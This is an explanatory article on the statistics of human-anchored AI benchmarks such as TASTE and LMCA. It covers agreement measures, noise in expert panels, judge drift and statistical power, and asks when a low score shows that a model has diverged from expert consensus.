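# Whether a human-anchored benchmark can detect when an AI model has diverged from expert consensus

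## What is compared, and what counts as divergence

A human-anchored benchmark is a test for AI models whose answer key consists of human judgements. A model might rate an essay or pick the better of two research proposals, and its score is its agreement with what qualified people decided about the same material. Most familiar AI tests have a firmer basis, such as running the model's code or checking its answer against one a mathematician already has. Human judgements are used where no such check exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, a field that often has to forecast the behaviour of systems nobody has built yet. The LMCA dataset contains expert ratings of arguments on conceptual questions, which *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes as questions that have no accessible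 true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments.

Showing that a model has departed from expert consensus and showing that it is wrong require separate evidence. Readers may be tempted to draw the first conclusion, and often the second as well, from a low score on such a test.

### From items to a score

The builder of a test starts with a set of items, such as proposals or arguments. A panel of experts judges each item, usually alone at first and with a written rubric. The builder then reduces the judgments on each item to a single answer, the anchor. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of first-person visual comprehension, uses the majority vote of three annotators, who discuss an item if all three give different answers. LMCA uses the mean of the experts' overall ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation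 that tracks benchmark results. Baig and colleagues had researchers rate alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings, and then used the revised preference of one confident researcher.

A majority label does not show whether the vote was three to zero or two to one. A mean of 5 can come from ratings of 5, 5 and 5 or from ratings of 1, 5 and 9, and in the second case the panel has no consensus for a model to diverge from. Discussion clears up misreadings, but two people who have talked no longer give independent judgements, so Baig and colleagues checked each anchor against researchers from a different discussion pair. A held-out expert is someone whose judgements did not go into the anchor, and the human agreement level is the rate at which held-out experts match the anchor.

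The model then gets the same items, ideally with the same rubric, and returns a choice, a rating or a ranking. Ratings of single items also imply a ranking. A formula turns the model's and the anchor's judgements into one number.

### The measures, on five proposals

There are many such formulas. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of AI judges, lists nine that studies commonly report. Five of them matter most here, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Experts and a model rate five proposals from 0 to 10:

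| Proposal | Experts' mean | Model | Experts' rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Five proposals make ten pairs. The model orders eight of them as the experts do and reverses two, A–B and D–E, so its percentage agreement on pairs is 80%. Random guessing would average 50%.

*Kendall's tau* rescales the same count so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs reversed and no ties among $n$ items,

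$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6.$$

Cooper and colleagues use a similar measure, the pairwise ranking error rate, which counts a reversed pair as one error and a pair that the model rates equal as half an error. They also have a version that weights each error by the difference between the two expert ratings. They argue that when those ratings are nearly equal, an error matters less and is less certain to be an error.

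*Spearman's rho* works from $d_i$, the difference between the two ranks of item $i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

Rho squares the differences in rank, so it falls faster than tau when one item lands far from its place. A model that put C first and otherwise kept the experts' order would also reverse two pairs, so its tau would again be 0.6, but its rho would be 0.7.

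*Pearson correlation* uses the ratings themselves. Let $u_i$ be the model's rating of item $i$ minus the model's average rating, and $v_i$ the experts' rating minus the experts' average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2 \sum v_i^2}} = \frac{34}{\sqrt{26 \times 50}} \approx 0.94.$$

The result is high because both reversals concern proposals that the experts had nearly tied.

*Cohen's kappa* applies to categories. Suppose a rating of 5 or more means "fund". The experts fund A, B and C, and the model funds only A and B, so they agree on four proposals out of five. Kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side says "fund":

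$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.62.$$

The correction matters most when nearly all labels fall into one category. Two raters who each say "yes" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports high percentage agreement but low kappa among AI annotators on a very unbalanced category.

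The same table of ratings has produced figures from 0.6 to 0.94, so an "agreement of 0.8" means little without the formula. The measures also respond to different faults. The model in the example is on average one point harsher than the experts. Adding a point to each of its ratings raises kappa to 1 but leaves the pair count, tau, rho and Pearson correlation unchanged. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports the mean signed difference (judges' mean minus humans' mean) alongside its correlations, which makes such harshness visible.

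*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models' ratings of answer accuracy with those of three human annotators. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 or more with the annotators' average, but nine of those 36 fell short when the paper compared each model's kappa with the kappas among the humans. The comparison is a little fragile, since three annotators make only three human pairs, but it shows that a model's marks can correlate strongly with human marks while matching them less well.

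A model can score better on measures of distance by giving less extreme ratings, even if its opinions haven't changed. Cooper and colleagues imagine experts who only rate 0 or 1 and a model that agrees with them 80% of the time. If the model answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1, its mean squared error drops from 0.20 to about 0.16. On their dataset, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a constant guess of the dataset's average. A benchmark builder who cares about the order of the ratings will therefore prefer a ranking measure, but it won't show whether the model rates more harshly than the experts.

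### Three models with one score

The score measures the distance between the model's judgement and the experts' consensus. The truth about the item does not enter into the calculation. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) likewise separates disagreement from error. One of its authors and an AI judge marked the same answers as correct or incorrect and agreed on 342 of 348. The paper treats the other six as items on which two competent raters differed, rather than as mistakes by the judge.

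The size of the distance also doesn't reveal its cause. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared several agreement measures on the same AI judges and found that they showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into where the disagreements came from. For example, three models could each choose the better proposal in 100 pairs and match the experts on 70, but differ from them on the other 30 for different reasons.

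- Guesser sees what the experts see in 40 pairs and tosses a coin for the other 60, of which it gets 30.
- Leaner judges as the experts do, except that it picks the longer of two proposals whenever they are close. This costs it 30 pairs.
- Dissenter picks the proposal that really is better every time. The experts are wrong about 30 pairs.

Running the test again would distinguish Guesser from the other two models, because only about half of its 30 misses would recur, whereas Leaner and Dissenter would miss the same 30 pairs as before. Leaner's misses would also correlate with proposal length. But if the experts went wrong because they favor long proposals, Dissenter's misses would correlate with length just as closely, in the opposite direction. The pattern shows that the model and the panel weigh length differently, but we cannot tell from the panel's own ratings which of them weighs it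 badly.

Another hundred pairs of the same kind would not help much either. Reynolds (2026) makes the general point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, using Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Observations that fit rival descriptions equally well give no reason to prefer one, and more observations drawn by the same narrow rule may not break the tie.

### Divergence, bias, noise and drift

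From here on, divergence means a systematic difference between a model's judgements and expert consensus that is larger than a competent individual expert's. Leaner and Dissenter qualify if experts typically match the anchor on, say, 80 pairs. Guesser is a poor judge but does not qualify, because its misses follow no pattern and change from run to run.

The comparison includes an individual expert because experts do not match their own consensus perfectly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, expect that even a maximally good judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, since the human ratings contain noise. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the comparison by leaving out one annotator at a time and measuring, item by item, how well that person and the model each agree with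 the remaining annotators. For each annotator $j$, $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.

Calderon and colleagues designed this test to justify replacing people with models, so its null hypothesis is that the model is the worse choice, $\rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of a machine. A model may fail the test because there were too few items to show that it is good enough, so failure does not establish divergence. Establishing divergence requires reversing the hypotheses and showing that the model agrees with the panel less well than the left-out experts do.

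Bias is a departure from the anchor that runs in one direction, such as harshness or a preference for long texts. The six disagreements in *Grounded or Guessing?* split evenly, three stricter than the human and three more lenient, so they give no sign of bias, though six is a very small number to judge from. Bias can be part of a divergence or too slight to count as one.

Drift is a change in a model's agreement with a fixed anchor from one version or date to the next. The term comes from the study of measuring instruments. *Instrumental drift*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), defines it as a gradual change in readings caused by the instrument rather than by a change in the quantity measured. AI models can also change abruptly, when a provider replaces one version with another. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied companies that use an AI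 judge to monitor a product, where a falling score may reflect a worse product or a changed judge. Li has the current judge regularly re-score a set of items whose human labels are fixed. Changes to the product don't affect these items, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

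Drift can take several forms. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had neighbouring versions of three open-weight models score a fixed pool of machine-learning proposals twice, to separate the effect of a version change from ordinary noise. They distinguish a moved origin, where all scores rise or fall together, from a changed order, where items swap ranks in a way that rescaling cannot correct. The new Qwen version mostly showed a moved origin, scoring about a third of a standard deviation more leniently. A model can also lose resolution. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while still writing a specific rationale for each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that severity shifted in all five version changes it examined, but in no consistent direction.

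The expert panel can also change, through new opinions or new members. If it re-rates the items two years later and a new model version scores lower against the new ratings, either the panel or the model may have changed. Scoring the old version against the new ratings helps to tell which. If the old version's score falls by the same amount, the panel has changed, whereas if its score holds, the model has. Frozen labels, like Li's, keep the panel's changes out of the measurement, but they eventually reflect outdated expert opinion. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), on AI reviewers of scientific papers, therefore recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each new version.

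### From a score to a verdict

A score supports the conclusion that a model has diverged only when combined with assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measurement $M$ and the assumptions $A$ together imply the inference $I$. The researcher should state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The argument for divergence is as follows.

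1. The experts really agree. In the astronomy pilot of *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.17, and the paper proposes measuring human agreement before scoring any judge at all.
2. The gap between the model and the experts exceeds sampling error. On five proposals, a random ordering would match the experts on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time.
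3. The measure registers this kind of difference. A uniformly harsh model can have a perfect tau.
4. The model understood the task and gave its own judgement. A model that took 1 for the best mark, where the experts took it for the worst, could reverse every pair while sharing every one of their opinions.
5. Therefore the model has diverged from expert consensus.

The premises also have to concern the same population, task and outcome. Reynolds argues that two well-supported findings need not form a chain, because any of these can change between them. If the builder measured human agreement on all the items but the model's gap only on the hardest ones, premises 1 and 2 may both be true without together supporting the conclusion.

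Calling the model wrong requires the further assumption that the expert consensus is right on the items where the two disagree. A good overall record does not guarantee this. A panel that is right about 90 pairs in 100 can still be wrong about most of the ten pairs on which a strong model disagrees with it.

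## Whether there is a consensus to diverge from

Experts often agree less than outsiders expect. Peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offers an unusually clean measurement of this agreement because the organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They randomly split the reviewers into two committees and compared their decisions on the 166 papers that both reviewed.

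| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have agreed on about 64%, and Cohen's kappa for the table is only 0.33. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the programme. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports nearly the same result from the 2021 repeat. There, the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, a rerun would have changed about half of the accepted list, and the scores correlated at about 0.58.

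An AI reviewer that disagreed with Committee 1 on a quarter of the papers would therefore have agreed with it as often as Committee 2 did. To call the AI divergent, one would need to know how much of that disagreement reflects disagreement among the experts themselves.

Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Setting harshness aside, about half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share, so a single reviewer's reliability, meaning the share of the variation that would recur with other experts, was about 0.50.

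### How noise in the anchor lowers a score

A benchmark builder can reduce this noise by averaging. Suppose that a share $r$ of the variance in one expert's ratings is common to all experts, and the rest, $1-r$, is particular to each. Averaging $k$ experts leaves the common part alone and divides the particular part by $k$, so the average has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

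This is the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing. With five raters, a single-rater reliability of 0.3 becomes $1.5/2.2 \approx 0.68$. Each additional rater helps less. Ten raters give 0.81, and reaching 0.9 takes 21.

The formula assumes that the experts' private opinions are independent, which may not have held in the NeurIPS experiment. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the average scores of two such committees should correlate at 0.75. They correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence find this consistent with 0.50, but 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, not two committee averages. A likely explanation for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, so their scores shared reactions that a different committee would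 not have had. If so, a builder who estimates reliability from experts who have talked to each other will overestimate it.

Noise in the anchor lowers every model's score, even that of a model that shares the experts' opinions exactly. Think of the anchor as the panel's settled opinion plus noise, and of the model's rating as the model's settled opinion plus noise. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated, they widen the spread of both sets of ratings but add nothing to their covariance. The observed correlation is then

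$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{anchor}} \times R_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $R$ is a reliability. The "true" correlation is the one between the two settled opinions, and either opinion may be wrong about the world. With a true correlation of 0.9, an anchor reliability of 0.6 and a model reliability of 0.95, the observed figure is $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.68$. Someone who saw only the 0.68 might conclude that the model had departed a long way from the experts.

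Analysts can reverse this attenuation formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root, but the estimate depends heavily on the reliability they assume. If the anchor's reliability were 0.8, the same 0.68 would imply a true correlation of 0.78, much further from consensus than 0.9. If it were 0.4, the result would be 1.10, which is impossible, so one of the inputs would have to be wrong. When a benchmark reports a model's correlation without the anchor's reliability, readers cannot tell whether the model diverges or the panel is noisy.

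### TASTE: agreement by selection

Averaging was not the route that Baig and colleagues took with TASTE. They looked for the cases on which researchers already agreed.

The study began with 93 proposals that safety researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted those proposals, then wrote new proposals in reply. The final set had 45 questions with three model-written proposals each, 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for the work of a full-time safety researcher, and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Each researcher had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone,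 or six minutes per proposal. The researchers then spent an hour discussing those 15 proposals in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The numbers of comparisons are in brackets.

| Preferences kept | Before discussion | After discussion |
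|---|---|---|
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |
| Weak confidence | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium confidence | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong confidence | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |

The initial agreement of 53% is barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise it, and strong confidence alone raised it only to 59%. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, which made up about a fifth of the total. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83%, but that figure is based on only 18 comparisons.

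Agreement this low can also make noise look like a meaningful result, such as parity between AI and human work. In a separate exercise, without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

Eighteen comparisons were too few for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, which the common 1-to-5 scale allows. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked whether the two scores put the proposals in the same order as the label. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate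 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

Human agreement on the final test was 77% on the 85 pairs where the outside scores did not tie. It was 83% on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain after dropping every pair with one of the four most frequent proposals. The human figure for TASTE therefore varies by about 13 points depending on reasonable choices about which pairs to count. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly by the effect on agreement and then measured agreement on the same ratings, which tends to inflate the figure. But two outsiders may use the 1-to-5 scale differently, which makes them appear to agree less than they do.

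#### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. Because a model did the sorting, the share for each cause is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
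| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, which discussion can often resolve. Averaging the two partners' solo scores gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% for strong preferences after discussion. Discussion therefore seems to have done more than combine two opinions, though it can also pass a mistake from one partner to the other.

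The two largest causes, which together account for 44%, are harder to remove. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple study of whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces, calling it a natural first step, while their partner thought the idea was unoriginal. They understood each other and neither had made a careless mistake, but they largely kept their original rankings. On a pair like this, a model can match either researcher's ranking, but it can't diverge from a consensus because there isn't one.

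#### Whose preference the label records

Each TASTE label is a single researcher's preference, so a few people can dominate the test. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, that researcher and two others together supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. The standard prompt instructs the model to set aside its own taste and predict the rating of the researcher who set the label.

The confidence filter partly explains the imbalance, since it selects people who tend to feel sure as well as pairs that are clear. The researcher behind the 38 labels also made 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons in the table above. Others agreed with that researcher in 62% of those 30, and with the rest of the panel in about 75% of the other 28. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to think the most confident rater was the most representative.

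The majority of the outside researchers agrees with the label on 63 pairs and disagrees with it on 16. The other 13 pairs have ties or no usable comparison. A model that sides with the majority on the 16 disputed pairs loses the point for each one. But contested labels are not the main reason for low model scores, since Fable 5, the best model in the paper at 60% overall, reached only 64% on the 63 supported pairs.

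### LMCA: agreement about arguments

Cooper and colleagues tried to get more agreement by changing what the experts judge. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether utilitarianism is correct, but people on both sides can often agree that a given objection misses its target. Each item in LMCA is therefore a short position text with a critique of it, and experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

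- centrality, or how much the position depends on the point under attack
- strength, or how well the attack on that point succeeds
- correctness of the critique's claims
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the text is beside the point
- single issue, or how far the critique keeps to one objection
- an overall rating

One position text contains an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the same three raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters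 clearly agree, for a reason anyone can check, and the model's rating of the first critique is far from theirs.

To find out how typical such agreement is, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. The paper measures distance as a weighted average of the differences across the dimensions, so 0 means identical ratings. The raters' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 from the final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 from it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was at 0.169.

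That comparison slightly favors the human raters, because the average includes each rater's own final rating but not GPT-5's. A fairer comparison measures distance from Emery Cooper's first ratings. On 209 critiques that she and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, GPT-5 was still clearly further from her ratings than Oesterheld was, at 0.208 versus 0.139.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Careful rereading narrowed the differences considerably even before the discussion. When Cooper double-checked her ratings, their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Three large disagreements remained after all the discussion: one about how to read a text, one about how compelling a thought experiment was, and one about whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

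The raters were a small group, and four of them wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Outside the test set, the anchor also depends heavily on Emery Cooper. Cooper and colleagues report that she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the August 2026 version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments must have only one rating. (The similar figure of 1,458 in an earlier draft counts ratings, not arguments.) Cooper also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges. This recheck can catch mistakes that the AI judges did not make, but not mistakes she shares with them.

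#### The ceiling and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch AI reports the LMCA score as a Pearson correlation multiplied by 100, so the expected ceiling of about 85 is a correlation of about 0.85. Under the attenuation formula, a noiseless model that agrees perfectly with the panel's settled opinion scores the square root of the anchor's reliability, so the ceiling corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72. This is much higher than the 0.50 for a single NeurIPS reviewer, though the two panels judged very different material.

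LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent, and DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 ± 2.1, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The top scores on LMCA were also well below its ceiling.

The index is poorly suited to detecting divergence, even if it measures reasoning well. A model with full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench but random ratings on LMCA would still score 40. A new version of a model could also raise its index score by becoming more consistent, even as its judgments of argument quality moved further from the experts'. The LMCA score on its own is a better measure for tracking divergence.

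### Why a model can beat the human agreement level

A model could agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, because a held-out expert's judgments contain noise particular to that expert, and a model's judgments may contain less noise.

Suppose again that a single rater has a reliability of 0.3 and that the anchor, averaged from five experts, has a reliability of 0.68. A sixth expert would correlate with that anchor at about $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.68} \approx 0.45$. A model that reproduced the panel's settled opinion without noise would reach $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.83$. The model would score almost twice as high as the expert while adding nothing to what the panel as a whole already knew.

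The same holds for pairwise choices. Suppose that two researchers each side with the consensus independently, with the same probability $q$ on every pair. They agree when both side with it or both depart from it, so their rate of agreement is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. For TASTE's 77%, $q$ is about 0.87. A model that always sided with the consensus would score 87%, compared with the human figure of 77%. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so 87% is only an illustration, but scoring above 77% would not by itself put a model beyond what the test can measure.

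Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do call agreement among human experts a ceiling in *ICBCBench*, a benchmark of financial research reports. They asked financial experts to score reports by five AI research systems and compared the scores with those of AI judges. The experts' rankings correlated with one another at 0.638 and with the AI judges' at 0.643. Li and colleagues find it remarkable that the judges reached the ceiling. Because individual experts are noisy, however, a consistent judge that had learned roughly what experts value could correlate with them considerably more strongly than they correlate with one another. The difference of 0.005 means little in any case, since the second figure has a spread of 0.227 and the comparison used 36 samples on 15 questions.

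Before calculating these figures, Li and colleagues discarded the samples on which a measure of agreement among the experts was below zero. Such a filter can create the appearance of consensus. If two people rank five reports at random, their rank correlation averages zero over many trials, but it averages 0.44 over only the trials in which it is positive. The experts in ICBCBench surely did better than chance, but part of their 0.638 may be due to the filter. The filter did not select for agreement with the AI judges, so it probably raised the human figure more than the judges' figure.

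Matching the human agreement level is also weaker evidence of shared opinion than it sounds. In the example with five raters, suppose a model has a reliability of 0.95 and scores 0.45, just like the sixth expert. After correcting for noise, its correlation with the panel's settled opinion is only 0.56. The model has not diverged, because it is no further from the consensus than one expert is. But different experts depart from the consensus in different directions, and a committee averages much of that out. If a funder replaced the whole committee with copies of this model, they would all depart in the same direction, and averaging their scores would not correct for it.

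### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The filters make TASTE narrower but more useful, because without them it could barely have distinguished good judgement from guessing. Under the simple model of pair choices, the unfiltered agreement of 53% means that a perfect judge of the consensus would match the labels only 62% of the time, 12 points above guessing. At the filtered agreement of 77%, the same judge would match them 87% of the time, 37 points above guessing.

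The confidence filter and the two-point rule greatly reduce coverage. After discussion, Baig and colleagues could check about 8,500 preferences between proposals for different questions against other researchers' scores, but only 135 passed both. The excluded preferences include most of the close calls that a research manager would want help with. A similar filter on the NeurIPS data would keep only the 123 papers on which the two committees agreed, including 101 that both rejected. A model that rejected every paper would match the committees on 82% of that test, and the test would leave out the 43 papers on which they disagreed.

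A model's behaviour on the discarded items can still matter a great deal. Suppose safety researchers are evenly split on whether to fund research into models' internal workings or research into how to contain them, and a model used to screen proposals nearly always prefers the first. Over a few hundred decisions, it would reshape the field. TASTE would not detect this, because the filters rarely keep pairs on which researchers split evenly.

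When an item's label could as easily have gone the other way, a model's agreement with it is uninformative. The builder can instead compare how often the experts and the model choose each kind of proposal. If the experts choose the first kind in 50 contested pairs out of 100 and the model chooses it in 95, the model has a systematic preference that the panel as a whole lacks. To detect this preference, the builder has to keep the contested pairs and every expert's individual vote.

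## How large a divergence the test can detect

Even on pairs where the experts agree, a model can score well or badly by luck, and luck matters more when there are fewer pairs. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues published the scores of 19 models on TASTE's 92 pairs.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 58–60% | Fable 5 (60), Kimi K3 (59), Grok 4.5 (58) |
| 54–56% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (56), Opus 4.8 (55), Opus 4.5 (54) |
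| 51–52% | Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max (52), Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 (51) |
| 48–49% | Opus 4.7 (49), GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (48) |
| 41–46% | GLM 5.2 (46), Opus 4.6 (45), Gemini 3.1 Pro (41) |

A model that tosses a coin for every pair scores 50% on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the departure due to luck) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 points. About 95% of such models would land within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, so between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5 sits right at the edge of that range, and Baig and colleagues call its score narrowly above chance. The other 18 models are inside it.

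If all nineteen models had answered by coin toss, the table would look much the same. On average, the best score would be about 60% and the worst about 40%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, compared with 5.1 for the published scores. Some of the models may still be better judges than others, but their ranking is very weak evidence of this. Baig and colleagues put each model's margin of error at roughly ten points either way and warn against drawing conclusions about which model is better.

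### The distance to the experts

A claim of divergence depends on how far the model falls short of the experts, whose 77% agreement is also an estimate. It comes from 85 pairs and has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 69% and 86%. The estimate also depends on which pairs were kept under the limit of ten per proposal. When Baig and colleagues dropped the surplus pairs at random, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

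Fable 5 is 17 points below the experts. If the two errors are unrelated, the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{5.1^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 6.8$ points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 31 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

For TASTE to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), which is 19 points here. TASTE would nearly always detect a model that guessed at random, because its agreement would be 27 points below the experts'. More often than not, it would miss a model whose true agreement was 65%.

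This calculation ignores the fact that the model and the experts judged mostly the same pairs. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, makes use of it. On 79 pairs, a majority of the outside researchers took one side or the other, and the published percentages imply roughly this table:

| | Fable 5 matches the label | Fable 5 misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside majority matches the label | 40 | 23 |
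| Outside majority misses it | 9 | 7 |

Fable 5 and the outside majority were both right on 40 pairs and both wrong on 7, so we can compare their agreement with the labels only on the other 32, where only one was right. If they were equally good, those 32 should split about evenly between them. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 9, in either direction, would then happen by chance about 2% of the time.

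### Repeated proposals

The 92 pairs are not separate pieces of evidence, although all of these figures are calculated as if they were. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, accounting for 40 of the 92. If a model judges one of these proposals to be weak and the researcher who set the labels thought it was very strong, the model can be marked wrong on ten pairs because of a single difference of opinion.

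The usual correction is the design effect. If items come in clusters of size $m$, and outcomes within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ items are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When clusters differ in size, $m$ is an average that gives large clusters more weight. Treating TASTE as four clusters of ten and 52 single pairs gives $m = (4 \times 10^2 + 52)/92 \approx 4.9$. Nobody has published $\rho$ for TASTE, so the table shows a range.

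| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective pairs | Standard error at chance | Score needed to beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 5.2 points | 60% |
| 0.1 | 66 | 6.2 points | 62% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 7.7 points | 65% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 9.0 points | 68% |

Even this is a little generous, because the 52 "single" pairs also share proposals with one another.

The repeated proposals affected some scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 56% overall but only about 40% on the 52 pairs without repeated proposals, so it must have matched about three quarters of the labels on the other 40 pairs. Fable 5 scored 62% on the 52 pairs, against about 70% for the experts. This 8-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points.

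At $\rho = 0.3$, the standard error of Fable 5's overall gap grows from 6.8 to about 10 points, so a gap of 17 points is no longer significant. The median model, at 52%, is 25 points below the experts, which is still 2.5 standard errors. TASTE therefore gives decent evidence that a typical model of August 2026 matched the labels less well than the experts did, but it leaves open whether Fable 5 did too.

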